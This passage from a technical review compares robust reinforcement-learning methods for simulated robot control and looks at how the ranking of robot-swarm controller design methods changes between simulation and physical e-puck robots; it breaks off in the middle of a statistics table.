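RARL also did better against a new adversary trained to disrupt each finished policy, but its training had included similar adversaries. The mass and friction tests are stronger evidence because neither method was trained with those changes. In independent tests on cart-pole, however, Glossop and colleagues found that RARL did only about as well as ordinary PPO and SAC.

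### An adversary that interferes with the motor commands

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary change the robot's commands instead of pushing its body. They tried two versions. In the takeover version, the adversary replaces the policy's command with its own with probability α at each step. In the blended version, the robot always executes a mixture:

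executed command = (1 − α) · policy's command + α · adversary's command.

A takeover resembles a sudden shove, while blending resembles a steady opposing force, such as extra weight. With α = 0.1, the adversary takes over for about 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode. The designer only has to choose α, not list possible masses or frictions, but the method prepares the policy only for changes that resemble altered commands.

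One of their proofs contains an example in which robustness does not lower unperturbed return. A policy makes a single choice between −1 and 1, and its reward is the square of the executed command. Always choosing 1 gives a reward of 1 when there is no interference. In the blended version with α = 0.1, the adversary responds with −1, which reduces the executed command to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the reward to 0.64.

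A policy that tosses a fair coin between −1 and 1 also earns a reward of 1 without interference. The adversary must choose before it knows the result of the toss, and its best choice is 0. The executed command is then 0.9 or −0.9, and the reward is 0.81 either way. The coin toss therefore raises the worst-case reward by 0.17 without lowering the nominal reward. However, Tessler and colleagues used deterministic policies in their experiments, so this mechanism cannot explain the results.

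Those experiments added the adversary to DDPG. Tessler and colleagues chose the training settings on Hopper, using five seeds per setting and scoring each policy on body masses it hadn't trained with. They then applied the settings to other MuJoCo tasks, varying the robot's mass and replacing some of its commands with random ones. On most tasks, both versions beat ordinary DDPG, with and without perturbations. The results on the other tasks are the fairer test, because the settings were chosen from many for their performance on Hopper.

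The two versions seem to have raised nominal return for different reasons. When Tessler and colleagues removed the adversary from data collection but kept the robust objective, the blended version retained most of its advantage, while the takeover version lost it. In another test, the takeover version outperformed DDPG even without the random noise that DDPG normally adds to explore. Its adversary may therefore have helped by forcing the robot into situations it wouldn't otherwise have reached.

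DDPG also left a lot of room for improvement. In Raffin and colleagues' experiments, its return on Hopper was less than a third of SAC's. A method that makes DDPG explore better could raise both nominal and perturbed return and still be far from the point where improving one requires lowering the other.

The main exception was InvertedPendulum, a version of cart-pole, where the takeover version did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings chosen on Hopper may not suit this task, or that the adversary was so strong that the robot couldn't learn to balance. One test gives the second explanation some support. When they updated the adversary more often relative to the robot's policy, performance fell, though the policy also received fewer updates.

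Robust training also could not raise unperturbed return on InvertedPendulum, because ordinary training with TRPO already reached the task's maximum of 1,000 points in Pinto and colleagues' experiments. RARL, the robust method, matched that score.

### Worst-case value estimates

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, built the disturbance into the critic. An ordinary critic adjusts its estimate for a command towards a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Their robust critic considers where the same command would have led under several versions of the physics and uses the lowest estimate:

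target = r + γ · min over p of Q(s′_p, a′).

Here s′_p is the next state under physics p, a′ is the command the policy would give in that state, and Q is the critic's estimate of the return that follows.

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the estimates for the next state are 100 under the nominal pole length and 90 and 60 under two other lengths. The ordinary target uses the nominal estimate and is 1 + 99 = 100. The robust target uses the lowest estimate and is 1 + 59.4 = 60.4. A milder "soft-robust" target uses the average of the three and is 1 + 82.5 = 83.5. The robust critic therefore gives a low value to commands that would fail with a different pole, although the robot trains only with the nominal pole.

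Mankowitz and colleagues added this critic to MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimisation), which shifts the policy towards commands with high estimates while keeping each new policy close to the last. They tested it on nine tasks from Google DeepMind's Control Suite, with five runs per task. Each robust critic used three versions of the physics, and the perturbed tests used three others. In these tests, robust MPO scored higher than ordinary MPO on all nine tasks. The soft-robust version beat ordinary MPO on eight but did not outperform robust MPO.

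Some tests went well beyond the training range. On the two Walker tasks, the robust critic was trained with thighs 0.225 to 0.25 metres long and tested with thighs of 0.35 to 0.4 metres, up to 78 per cent longer than the nominal thigh. On Cartpole Swingup, two of the three test lengths were within the training range, so that result mostly shows robustness to changes seen in training.

Mankowitz and colleagues plotted unperturbed return on two tasks, Cartpole Balance and Pendulum Swingup, and described the robust versions of MPO as competitive with ordinary MPO there. On these simple tasks, a large gain under perturbation therefore came with little or no loss of unperturbed return. This is weak evidence about walking and running, where a cautious policy could lose speed.

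The choice of nominal physics also favoured the robust versions. The nominal value lay at one end of the range that the robust critic used, and most test conditions lay towards or beyond the other end. When Mankowitz and colleagues moved the nominal pole length on Cartpole Balance closer to the test lengths, ordinary and robust MPO scored about the same. But robust MPO remained clearly ahead on Pendulum Swingup when they moved the nominal value to the middle of the range.

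Two further experiments tested whether robust MPO had simply benefited from more data, since its critic used three possible next states for each command. Tripling the number of training episodes for ordinary MPO didn't help, and sometimes reduced its return. Training ordinary MPO in all three versions of the physics didn't close the gap either. This second experiment compares robust MPO with domain randomisation, which averages over versions of the simulator, whereas the robust critic takes the minimum. It covered only two tasks and three versions, so it doesn't show that a worst-case critic beats domain randomisation in general.

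An uncertainty set that is too wide can also lower return in conditions closer to the nominal one. On Cartpole Balance, Mankowitz and colleagues increased the longest pole in the critic's uncertainty set to 3.5 metres and tested on poles of 2.0 to 2.3 metres. The robust policy did worse than one trained with a better-matched set, though still better than ordinary MPO.

### Training on the hardest bodies

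EPOpt (ensemble policy optimisation) trains a policy on a range of simulated bodies. In Packer and colleagues' version, each round of training runs 100 episodes and draws new physical parameters for each one. The algorithm then updates the policy using only the fraction ε of episodes with the lowest returns. Packer and colleagues set ε to 1 for the first 100 rounds and to 0.1 afterwards, so later updates used only the worst ten episodes.

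Using every episode would be ordinary domain randomisation, which maximises average return. As ε shrinks, the objective moves towards worst-case return. EPOpt is therefore a compromise between average and worst-case return. It can be added to different learning algorithms, and Packer and colleagues combined it with PPO and with A2C.

They also tested RL², which is designed to adapt to each body. Its policy is a recurrent network that receives the previous command and reward along with the current observation. The network keeps its memory across two episodes with the same body, so it may be able to infer that body's properties. In theory, this memory can improve performance in every environment.

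Packer and colleagues made three versions of each of six tasks: fixed, with default parameters; random, with parameters drawn from a range around the defaults; and extreme, with parameters drawn from outside that range. They evaluated every algorithm on all nine pairings of training and test versions. They measured success rate instead of return. For HalfCheetah and Hopper, success meant walking 20 metres.

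The table gives average success rates over the six tasks. A2C, PPO and their EPOpt variants use networks without memory here. The last column is the geometric mean of the success rates in three tests: training on fixed and testing on random, training on fixed and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme. A very low rate in one test therefore lowers the mean sharply.

| Algorithm | Fixed for training and testing | Random for training and testing | Test parameters outside the training range |
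|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt-A2C | 2.5% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| EPOpt-PPO | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| RL²-A2C | 45.8% | 46.3% | 33.5% |
| RL²-PPO | 22.2% | 29.9% | 21.4% |

EPOpt raised PPO's success rate in all three columns, but A2C with EPOpt failed to learn most tasks, even with a fixed body. Both RL² variants scored below the plain algorithms they extended. RL²-A2C's only clear success was on Pendulum, where it succeeded almost every time with the fixed and random versions. Packer and colleagues concluded in 2018 that plain A2C and PPO generalised better than most of the specialised variants.

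The averages hide differences between tasks. On Hopper, PPO's success rate was 85.5 per cent in the first column, 39.7 in the second and 10.4 in the third. EPOpt nearly doubled the second figure and significantly improved the third. It also helped on HalfCheetah and Pendulum, but EPOpt-PPO generalised less well than PPO on the other three tasks, which offer only a few fixed commands. The tasks where EPOpt helped allow any command within a range. Walking robots need this kind of command too, so the evidence for using EPOpt-PPO on them is better than the overall conclusion suggests.

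The policies in the first column trained with a fixed body, so EPOpt-PPO's rise from 78.2 to 85.4 per cent is weak evidence that robust training improves nominal return. The worst tenth of episodes differed from the rest only through chance and the policy's own random commands. A more relevant comparison is between a policy trained on random bodies and one trained on the fixed body, with both tested on the fixed body. Packer and colleagues report that the policy trained on random bodies sometimes did better. Their explanation is that the variation can stabilise training enough for the algorithm to find a better policy.

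The success rate doesn't measure speed, so a Hopper that walks 20 metres slowly scores the same as one that covers the distance quickly. If robust training made a policy slower but steadier, its nominal return would fall while its success rate stayed the same or rose. These results can't rule out that tradeoff.

### A shared set of robust tests

The robust methods so far were tested with different baselines, tasks and perturbations, so their gains are hard to compare. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides a common test suite of six MuJoCo tasks, including Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker and Ant. Each task has two ready-made uncertainty sets, and researchers can change the physical parameters with the same commands in every task. The suite also includes four baseline methods.

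Zouitine and colleagues distinguish methods that sample only the nominal physics from methods that can sample the whole uncertainty set. The nominal-only methods have stronger mathematical foundations but tend to score lower because they can't learn from other physics. RRLS therefore includes only methods that sample the whole set.

M2TD3, a later method of this type, is a worst-case version of TD3. Its critic estimates the return for a given state, command and set of physical parameters. The adversary picks the parameters with the lowest estimate, and the robot's policy moves towards commands that raise that estimate. RARL's adversary applies forces instead, so it can only imitate a change in mass or friction.

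Many of these adversaries can change the disturbance at every step during training, but RRLS tests its baselines with physics that stays fixed during an episode. As with a rectangular uncertainty set, the policy is then trained for harsher conditions than it faces in the test. This could make it too cautious and lower its return, even under perturbation.

### How much randomisation to use

Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, tested whether domain randomisation favours some algorithms over others. They trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 Control Suite tasks with six seeds each, either without randomisation or at one of four levels of it. The table gives the randomisation ranges as multiples of each parameter's default value.

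| Training level | Mass | Joint damping | Motor strength | Friction | Link length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.70 | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–2.00 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–3.00 | 0.50–1.60 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.80–1.20 |

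They tested every policy on the same two groups of 15 simulated robots, with ten episodes per robot. The near-nominal group came from the Narrow ranges. The shifted group came from the parts of the Broad ranges outside the Narrow ones, so each of its robots differed noticeably from the default in all five parameters.

All three algorithms could benefit from randomisation, but none benefited consistently more than the others. SAC improved substantially on two Walker tasks, walking and standing. All three did well after Narrow training on Finger Spin, in which a robotic finger spins an object. Wider randomisation lowered the return for several combinations of algorithm and task. Hamed and colleagues found no evidence that SAC or TD-MPC2 is less suited to randomised training than PPO, the usual choice for robots.

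Widening the randomisation range did not steadily improve robustness either. On the near-nominal robots, Narrow randomisation often beat no randomisation, but widening the range further could reduce the gain. On the shifted robots, Broad and Extensive training did not consistently beat Narrow or Moderate training, although only Broad and Extensive fully covered the test conditions. Narrow training did well on the shifted Finger Spin robots even though it included no robots like them.

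If training draws the five parameters independently, the ranges imply that only about 3 per cent of the robots in Broad training, and 0.2 per cent in Extensive training, fall within the shifted test ranges on all five. Only about one robot in 600 in Extensive training falls within the near-nominal ranges. These shares understate the relevant experience, because a policy can also learn from similar robots. But they support Hamed and colleagues' explanation that wider randomisation makes the task harder and leaves less experience with any particular kind of robot.

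The robots in the near-nominal test also differ from the default, so the test doesn't measure nominal return exactly. A policy trained without randomisation faces unfamiliar physics in both tests. A policy trained with narrow randomisation could therefore score best in the near-nominal test even if the randomisation slightly lowered its return on the default robot.

The transfer results are also limited because they use only the best run of each algorithm. This suits an engineer who trains several policies and deploys the best one, but it hides how often training fails and favours algorithms with variable results. Suppose that returns are normally distributed, and that algorithm A's runs average 700 points with a standard deviation of 100, while B's average 750 with a standard deviation of 20. The best of six runs would average about 827 for A and 775 for B, so selecting the best run would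 usually put A first. The spread that Hamed and colleagues plot is between test robots, so it does not measure differences between training runs.

SAC and TD-MPC2 generally learned in fewer simulated steps than PPO, but PPO often reached a high return in less training time. PPO ran 2,048 simulated robots in parallel, while the other two used their standard setup with one. The comparison is therefore between typical setups, and the order might change if SAC and TD-MPC2 also ran in parallel. A benchmark that fixes the number of steps would rank PPO lower than one that fixes the training time, even without perturbations.

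### How often robustness costs nominal return

The published comparisons can be sorted by what happened to nominal and perturbed performance relative to the corresponding standard algorithm.

| Robust method and baseline | Nominal performance | Perturbed performance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL and TRPO, average over seeds | Higher on four tasks | Higher under most changes in mass and friction | Gains in both |
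| Action-robust training and DDPG | Higher on most tasks | Higher on most tasks | Gains in both |
| EPOpt-PPO and PPO | 85.4% against 78.2% | 59.3% against 48.4% | Gains in both, on average |
| Robust MPO and MPO | Similar on two tasks | Higher on nine tasks | More robust at little or no measured cost |
| EPOpt-A2C and A2C | 2.5% against 78.1% | 2.4% against 63.7% | Gains in neither |
| Domain randomisation and none | Depends on the task and range | Depends on the task and range | Mixed |

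None of these comparisons clearly shows a policy gaining robustness and losing nominal return. RARL's best Hopper policy comes closest, with a nominal return 24 points below that of TRPO's best. But the published curves for changed physics are averages, so they don't show whether that RARL policy was more robust than TRPO's best.

Training for robustness should improve both unperturbed return and robustness if ordinary training often stops well below the Pareto front. An adversary or a varied simulator can then improve exploration or make poor training runs less common, and the resulting improvement outweighs any loss of speed. If this explanation is right, the gains should shrink as the baseline improves. The InvertedPendulum results fit this prediction, since TRPO already had a perfect score and RARL could only equal it.

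The most favourable results also come from the researchers who proposed the methods. Pinto, Tessler, Mankowitz and their colleagues all reported that their own algorithms performed better on most tasks. Packer, Hamed, Glossop and their colleagues tested methods they had not invented, and their results were more mixed. Researchers usually know best how to tune their own method, so their results may show what it can achieve with careful tuning rather than what other users should expect.

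If a robust method earns a higher return than its own baseline both with and without perturbation, their ranking doesn't reverse. A reversal is more likely against a different kind of algorithm, as when plain A2C overtook EPOpt-PPO outside the training range.

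## Rankings in simulation and on physical robots

The most extensive series of studies ranking the same design methods in simulation and on hardware uses swarms of small wheeled robots, not legged locomotion. Most of it comes from IRIDIA, a laboratory at the Université libre de Bruxelles, and uses the e-puck, a two-wheeled robot 7 centimetres across. Every robot in a swarm runs the same controller and can sense obstacles, light, the shade of the floor and other e-pucks within about 70 centimetres. A design method receives a task and a score to maximize, then searches for a controller in simulation, as the learning algorithms do in the MuJoCo comparisons.

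An e-puck can't fall over, so the size of its losses is a poor guide to walking robots. The mechanism may carry over, because a search can fit a controller too closely to a simulator whatever body the robot has. The experimental method also carries over. The researchers tested several design methods with the same simulator, tasks and robots, and moved the controllers to hardware unchanged.

### EvoStick and AutoMoDe-Vanilla

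EvoStick controls each robot with a neural network that has no hidden layer. The network's 24 sensor inputs and one constant input each connect to both wheels, giving 50 weights. EvoStick starts with 100 random networks and runs each one ten times in simulation. It then keeps the best 20, replaces the other 80 with randomly altered copies of those 20, and repeats. A budget of 200,000 simulations allows roughly 200 rounds.

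AutoMoDe-Vanilla (Vanilla) assembles controllers from twelve parts that its developers wrote by hand. Six are behaviours: exploring, stopping, moving towards or away from light, and moving towards or away from other robots. The other six are conditions for switching behaviour: a black, grey or white floor, many neighbours, few neighbours, or a fixed probability. A controller has at most four states, each with one behaviour and at most four outgoing transitions. For example, a robot might move towards its neighbours until it reaches a black floor and then stop. Every tenth of a second after that, it has a 25 per cent chance of setting off again.

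Vanilla finds its controllers with F-Race, which draws a batch of random controllers, runs them all from one starting arrangement after another, and drops those that do significantly worse than another controller.

*AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) compared EvoStick and Vanilla on aggregation, in which the robots gather in one area, and foraging, in which they carry virtual items to a nest. *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) reports that EvoStick performed better than Vanilla in simulation but worse on 20 physical e-pucks. This is a ranking reversal in the strict sense, because the score and the controllers stayed the same.

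Ligot and Birattari later ran the same two tasks with Chocolate, an improved version of Vanilla. They produced ten new controllers per method and task, and calculated what percentage of its simulated score each one lost on the robots. EvoStick's controllers lost 81 per cent on average and Chocolate's lost 29 per cent. With those average losses, an EvoStick controller would need a simulated score about 3.7 times as high as a Chocolate controller's to stay ahead on the robots (0.71/0.19).

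### The argument for restricting the controller

Francesca and colleagues explain the difference with an idea from statistics, the tradeoff between bias and variance. If a procedure uses random data to produce an estimate f̂ of a quantity f, its expected squared error is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (E[f̂] − f)² + Var(f̂).

The first term is the squared bias, and the second is the variance. A flexible model has little bias because it can fit almost any function, but it has high variance because it also fits the noise in its data. A restricted model has more bias and less variance, so its total error is lower than the flexible model's if the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises.

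In robot design, the simulator takes the place of the data. A neural network can respond to small peculiarities of the simulated sensors and friction, so choosing networks by their simulated score favours those that benefit from such errors. A controller built from twelve fixed parts cannot express most of those responses, but the restriction also rules out some good controllers. This is an analogy, because the robot experiments compare scores and do not measure the two terms.

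The two methods also used different search procedures, which could have caused the reversal. To check this, Francesca and colleagues built a third method, FnnStick, which tunes EvoStick's neural network with Vanilla's F-Race. FnnStick never beat EvoStick in simulation or in robot tests of ten controllers per method. F-Race therefore gives no general advantage on hardware. But it might work better on Vanilla's smaller set of controllers than on a network with 50 weights, so the check does not completely separate the effect of the controller from that of the search.

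*An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) then tested both methods on five new tasks. Researchers who had not helped develop the methods invented the tasks, so the choice of tasks is unlikely to have favoured Vanilla. Each method supplied one controller per task, and a swarm of 20 e-pucks ran each controller ten times.

| Task | Result on the robots |
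|---|---|
| Gather in a shelter with walls on three sides | Vanilla significantly better than EvoStick |
| Spread out while staying connected | EvoStick better than Vanilla |
| Cover the floor except for black areas | Differences of a few centimetres |
| Cover a white square and the edge of a black circle | Vanilla significantly better; EvoStick failed outright in 4 of 10 runs |
| Gather on a black patch near a light | Vanilla significantly better than EvoStick |

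Vanilla did significantly better over all five tasks. The second task is an exception to the bias–variance argument, because on that task the restricted method had more trouble on hardware than the neural network did.

The same five researchers also designed controllers themselves. Each had four hours on the first day to write any program they liked for one task, and four hours on the second day to solve a different task using only Vanilla's twelve parts. The unrestricted programs scored well in simulation but did poorly on the robots, which shows that human designers can also produce controllers that work only in the simulator. On the robots, the restricted programs did significantly better than the unrestricted ones, and also better than Vanilla's controllers.

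However, everyone worked without restrictions first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The best support for the restriction argument is that the first day's programs did well in simulation and then failed on the robots, which practice doesn't easily explain. The experiment also had only one controller per method and task, so its results are better evidence about those controllers than about the methods.

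In *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015) kept Vanilla's parts and improved only its search. Chocolate runs a series of races and samples each new batch of controllers near the survivors of the previous race. On the robots, Chocolate performed significantly better over the five tasks than Vanilla or the restricted human designers. A more powerful search therefore improved performance on hardware when the set of possible controllers was small.

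For this comparison, Francesca and colleagues ran the earlier Vanilla controllers again. By then the robots had worn, their firmware had changed, and the researchers had rebuilt the arena in a different position. Vanilla's controller for the shelter task had transferred satisfactorily from simulation to the robots in the first round. In the second, its performance differed significantly between simulation and reality, and it did significantly worse than the restricted human design. A ranking on physical robots therefore also depends on the robots' condition at the time of the test.

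### Nine neural methods on 20 robots

EvoStick is a basic method, so perhaps a more advanced way to train neural networks would have done better. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, tested this with nine neural methods:

- EvoStick itself;
- CMA-ES, the search method that Raffin and colleagues used for their oscillators, with and without a hidden layer in the network;
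- xNES, a close relative of CMA-ES, also with and without a hidden layer;
- four versions of NEAT, which evolves the connections of the network as well as their weights.

The experiments included Chocolate and RandomWalk for comparison. RandomWalk drives straight until it meets an obstacle, then turns for a random time. It was not optimized for any task, so a design method has failed if its controllers cannot beat it.

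The swarm had five tasks, each lasting two or three minutes: gathering on one of two black areas, reaching a home area, foraging, entering a shelter, and driving through a gate in the correct direction. Each of the ten design methods was allowed 200,000 simulations per design and produced ten controllers per task, 500 in all. Hasselmann and colleagues tested the controllers in simulation and on 20 e-puck robots, in random order. All the methods trained with simulator noise and random starting positions, the standard precautions against the reality gap.

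To combine tasks that were scored differently, Hasselmann and colleagues set the lowest performance of any design method on the robots to 0 and the highest to 1. On this scale, many simulated scores exceeded 1.

In simulation, the neural methods performed about as well as Chocolate and in some cases better, and every method was significantly better than RandomWalk. On the physical robots, all the neural methods performed much worse than in simulation, while Chocolate's performance dropped less and RandomWalk's stayed about the same. The neural methods were now significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than RandomWalk, so the ranking reversed wherever a neural method had beaten Chocolate in simulation.

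The few differences among the neural methods in simulation were no longer detectable on the robots, so their ranking disappeared rather than reversed. All nine performed close to a random walk, so the test could barely separate them and doesn't prove that they are equally good on hardware. Still, choosing among them by simulated score would have brought no measurable benefit on the robots.

Hasselmann and colleagues attribute Chocolate's success to its smaller set of possible controllers. But on the robots, networks with a hidden layer and about 350 weights performed similarly to networks with no hidden layer and 50 weights. If flexibility alone determined the loss in performance, the larger networks should have done worse, although both scored so close to failure that a difference might not show.

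Chocolate also had obstacle avoidance built into all its behaviours except stopping, whereas a neural network has to evolve it. Physical robots running the neural controllers tended to cluster, mostly against the walls. Hasselmann and colleagues think the cause was friction, since simulated robots slid along walls and past one another where real ones got stuck. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Chocolate did better because it had fewer options or because its options included a reliable way to avoid getting stuck. A fairer test of the restriction would be to build the same obstacle avoidance into the neural controllers.

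Hasselmann and colleagues concluded from RandomWalk's stable score that the simulator was reasonably faithful. That check is limited because RandomWalk makes robots turn away from obstacles and does nothing to gather them, so they rarely form the crowds in which the simulation was least accurate.

Crowding is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. In *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues, 2023), EvoStick's controllers typically failed to reproduce their simulated results even in swarms of only three robots. This preliminary study compared the e-puck with the Mercator, a wheeled robot with equivalent sensors and about three times the e-puck's size. The researchers produced ten controllers for each combination of two methods, two robots and three tasks.

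In simulation, EvoStick scored higher than Chocolate when each controller ran on the robot it was designed for, but Chocolate scored higher when the controllers ran on the other simulated robot. On physical robots, Chocolate's controllers also transferred better between the two platforms.

The ranking of the two robots also reversed with EvoStick, whose e-pucks did better than its Mercators in simulation but worse on hardware. Chocolate's e-pucks did better than its Mercators in both settings. The drop in performance on hardware therefore depends on the combination of method and robot, so a method's drop on one wheeled robot may not predict its drop on another.

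### Reversals between two simulators

*On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* shows that both a drop in performance and a rank inversion can occur when researchers design controllers in one simulator and test them in another, which serves as a pseudo-reality in place of the physical world. This challenges the common explanation that the reality gap exists because the world is more complex than any simulator.

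Ligot and Birattari built their pseudo-reality by changing only the noise settings of the original simulator. In the table, A is the simulator IRIDIA's researchers normally use to design controllers, B is the pseudo-reality, and the last column gives the range from which Ligot and Birattari later drew random pseudo-realities.

| Source of noise | A | B | Random models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0–0.20 |
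| Obstacle sensors | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0–0.10 |
| Light sensors | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0–1.50 |
| Floor sensors | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0–0.10 |
| Chance of failing to locate a neighbour | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70–1.00 |

B is noisier than A, so a performance loss in B might only mean that B is more difficult. In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, Ligot and Birattari therefore designed controllers in each simulator and tested them in both. Greater difficulty or complexity in B could explain a loss when controllers move from A to B, but not from B to A. Performance dropped even when the test simulator could not have been the more complex one, so a difference between the design and test conditions is enough to cause a drop.

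Model B's agreement with the physical robots is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ligot and Birattari found B by trial and error and stopped when it reproduced the earlier reversal between EvoStick and Vanilla. In a second experiment, they drew many models at random from around A instead of relying on B alone, and the results agreed with the first experiment. But they had also tuned the range of these random models to match the same physical results. Testing these pseudo-realities properly meant checking whether they could predict results that had not been used to construct them.

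### Predicting the order on hardware

Ligot and Birattari carried out that test in 2022 by collecting 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, which covered 18 design methods and 45 tasks. Each controller already had a score on physical e-pucks. They ran all of them in A, in B and in 1,380 random pseudo-realities, then compared the predicted scores θ̂ with the physical scores θ. Their measure of error was

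error = ((θ̂ − θ)/θ)².

An error of 1 can mean that the prediction was twice the true score. The study also measured how often each simulator correctly predicted which of two controllers would do better on the robots, using 43,520 pairs. The three families of controllers were neural, modular (such as Vanilla and Chocolate) and human-designed.

| Test simulator | Median error | Correct order, all pairs | Same family | Different families |
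|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the design simulator | 1.0 | 47% | 45.1% | 51% |
| B, the hand-picked pseudo-reality | 0.26 | 54% | 46% | 67.3% |
| One random pseudo-reality | 0.41 | 51% | 44.9% | 60.4% |

The design simulator predicted which of two controllers would win on the robots no better than chance. Its median error was almost 26 for neural controllers, equivalent to predicting about six times the true score, compared with 0.1 for modular controllers and 0.08 for human-designed ones.

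A second simulator greatly improved the predicted scores but only slightly improved the predicted order. Taking the median score over 30 random pseudo-realities raised the share of correctly ordered pairs to 53.4 per cent, which corresponds to a Kendall's τ of only about 0.07 if there are no ties. Using 500 pseudo-realities gave a lower share than using 30. How much a random model differed from A was almost unrelated to how well it predicted the order, so there was no obvious way to choose better models from the range.

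Some of these percentages probably understate how useful simulation is. If the collection includes all 90 neural controllers that Hasselmann and colleagues produced for each of their five tasks, pairs of those controllers account for about 20,000 of the 43,520 comparisons. Nearly all of those controllers performed badly on the robots, so many of these comparisons are between two failures. Ties may also partly explain why all three simulators fell below 50 per cent within families. Several tasks are scored by counting robots or items, so two controllers can easily tie, and a strict comparison might count a tied pair as wrong.

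Regret is the share of the better controller's physical performance that an engineer loses by choosing the controller that scored higher in simulation, so near-ties count for less. It averaged 0.26 for A, 0.24 for one random pseudo-reality and 0.22 for B. For pairs from different families, B's regret fell to 0.16.

B is therefore most useful for choosing between different kinds of controller. But Ligot and Birattari had tuned B until EvoStick performed worse than Vanilla, so even this success needs to be compared with a rule that always ranks modular controllers above neural ones. Such a rule might predict the order just as well without any simulation.

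B also predicted performance better than A did, but when Ligot and Birattari used EvoStick and Chocolate to design controllers in each simulator, the choice of simulator had no clear effect on how much of their simulated score the controllers lost on the robots. EvoStick's controllers lost 81 per cent when designed in A and 86 per cent when designed in B, while Chocolate's lost 29 and 25 per cent. Each method's two confidence intervals overlap. B was informative as a test partly because the design methods had not yet fitted their controllers to it.

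Ligot and Birattari conclude that the drops come from methods overfitting whichever model they use, not from the design simulator itself. Their experiment supports this for changes in noise, but it didn't improve the simulated friction, which Hasselmann and colleagues suspected of contributing to the drops. In the robot-arm comparison described earlier, fixing the simulator's contact physics brought its ranking much closer to the hardware ranking. Better physics might also help a swarm that gets stuck against walls.

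### Legged robots and the transferability approach

As with the swarms, the ranking reversed on Raffin and colleagues' elastic quadruped, where oscillators overtook SAC. This result fits the argument for restricted controllers, since the oscillators have few parameters and can produce only rhythmic movements. But a comparison of two controllers on one robot isn't enough to estimate how often rankings change for legged robots.

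Rankings for legged robots could be more or less stable than those for wheeled swarms. A small error in a simulated foot contact can make a walking robot fall, whereas an e-puck with a similar error usually keeps moving. But legged researchers often add domain randomisation before moving to hardware, while the swarm methods trained with fixed noise levels and did not use it. Large neural networks control physical legged robots, so transfer can succeed even when the set of possible controllers is large.

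A legged version of Hasselmann and colleagues' experiment would be expensive because five algorithms with ten training runs each would produce 50 policies to test on the robot, and some might damage it. A simple gait not optimized in the simulator could replace RandomWalk as the baseline and show whether each algorithm had achieved anything useful on hardware.

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux proposed in 2013 to use the robot during the search instead of only at the end. Their transferability approach, as Hasselmann and colleagues and Ligot and Birattari describe it, works in a loop:

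1. Run some candidate controllers both in simulation and on the robot, and record the difference in performance.
2. Fit a model that predicts this difference for controllers that have not run on the robot.
3. Continue the search in simulation, favouring controllers with a high score and a small predicted difference.
4. Run new candidates on the robot from time to time and update the model.

Suppose that gait P walks at 1.0 metre per second in simulation with a predicted loss of 0.7, while gait Q walks at 0.6 with a predicted loss of 0.1. A search that used only the simulator would choose P. The model predicts speeds of 0.3 for P and 0.5 for Q on the robot, so the order reverses. A small predicted loss isn't enough, because a robot that stands still in both settings loses no speed. The search has to account for both simulated performance and transferability, which can conflict, as nominal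 return and robustness do on the Pareto front.

*20 Years of Reality Gap*, a short paper on simulators in evolutionary robotics, makes the related proposal that future simulators should estimate a confidence level for each predicted score, so that a search can avoid behaviours that they simulate poorly. Such a simulator would assign lower confidence to a high score from an unusual foot contact than to the same score from an ordinary step.

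Both ideas aim to keep the search from choosing a controller whose score depends on simulator error. The transferability approach needs physical trials for each new task, and Ligot and Birattari suggest that pseudo-realities could replace some of them. In their own results, however, pseudo-realities predicted the hardware ranking of controllers within a single family hardly better than the design simulator did. This is a difficulty because a search spends most of its time comparing similar controllers.

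## When an observed reversal is a real difference

A reversal depends on two comparisons, one of return and one of robustness, and either can be wrong. Several of the reversals described so far are based on five or fewer training runs per algorithm, so some of them could be due to chance. Others could be due to how researchers tuned, scored and tested the algorithms.

### Five seeds and thirty seeds

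Suppose returns run from 0 to 1,000. Over all possible training runs, algorithm A averages 700 points without a push and 400 with one, while algorithm B averages 640 and 460. The true ranking reverses, with a gap of 60 points in each condition. Individual runs vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 100 points.

That spread is realistic. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained four algorithms 100 times on each of 48 Control Suite tasks, which all have the same range of returns. Late in training, the standard deviation between runs averaged 133 points for PPO, 85 for SAC, 72 for TD-MPC2 and 34 for its predecessor, TD-MPC.

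With n runs per algorithm, the observed gap between A and B has a standard error of

SE = 100 × √(2/n).

If the averages are roughly normal, the observed gap has the right sign with probability Φ(60/SE), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the errors in the two conditions are independent, the probability that both observed orders are right is the square of that.

| | 5 seeds each | 30 seeds each |
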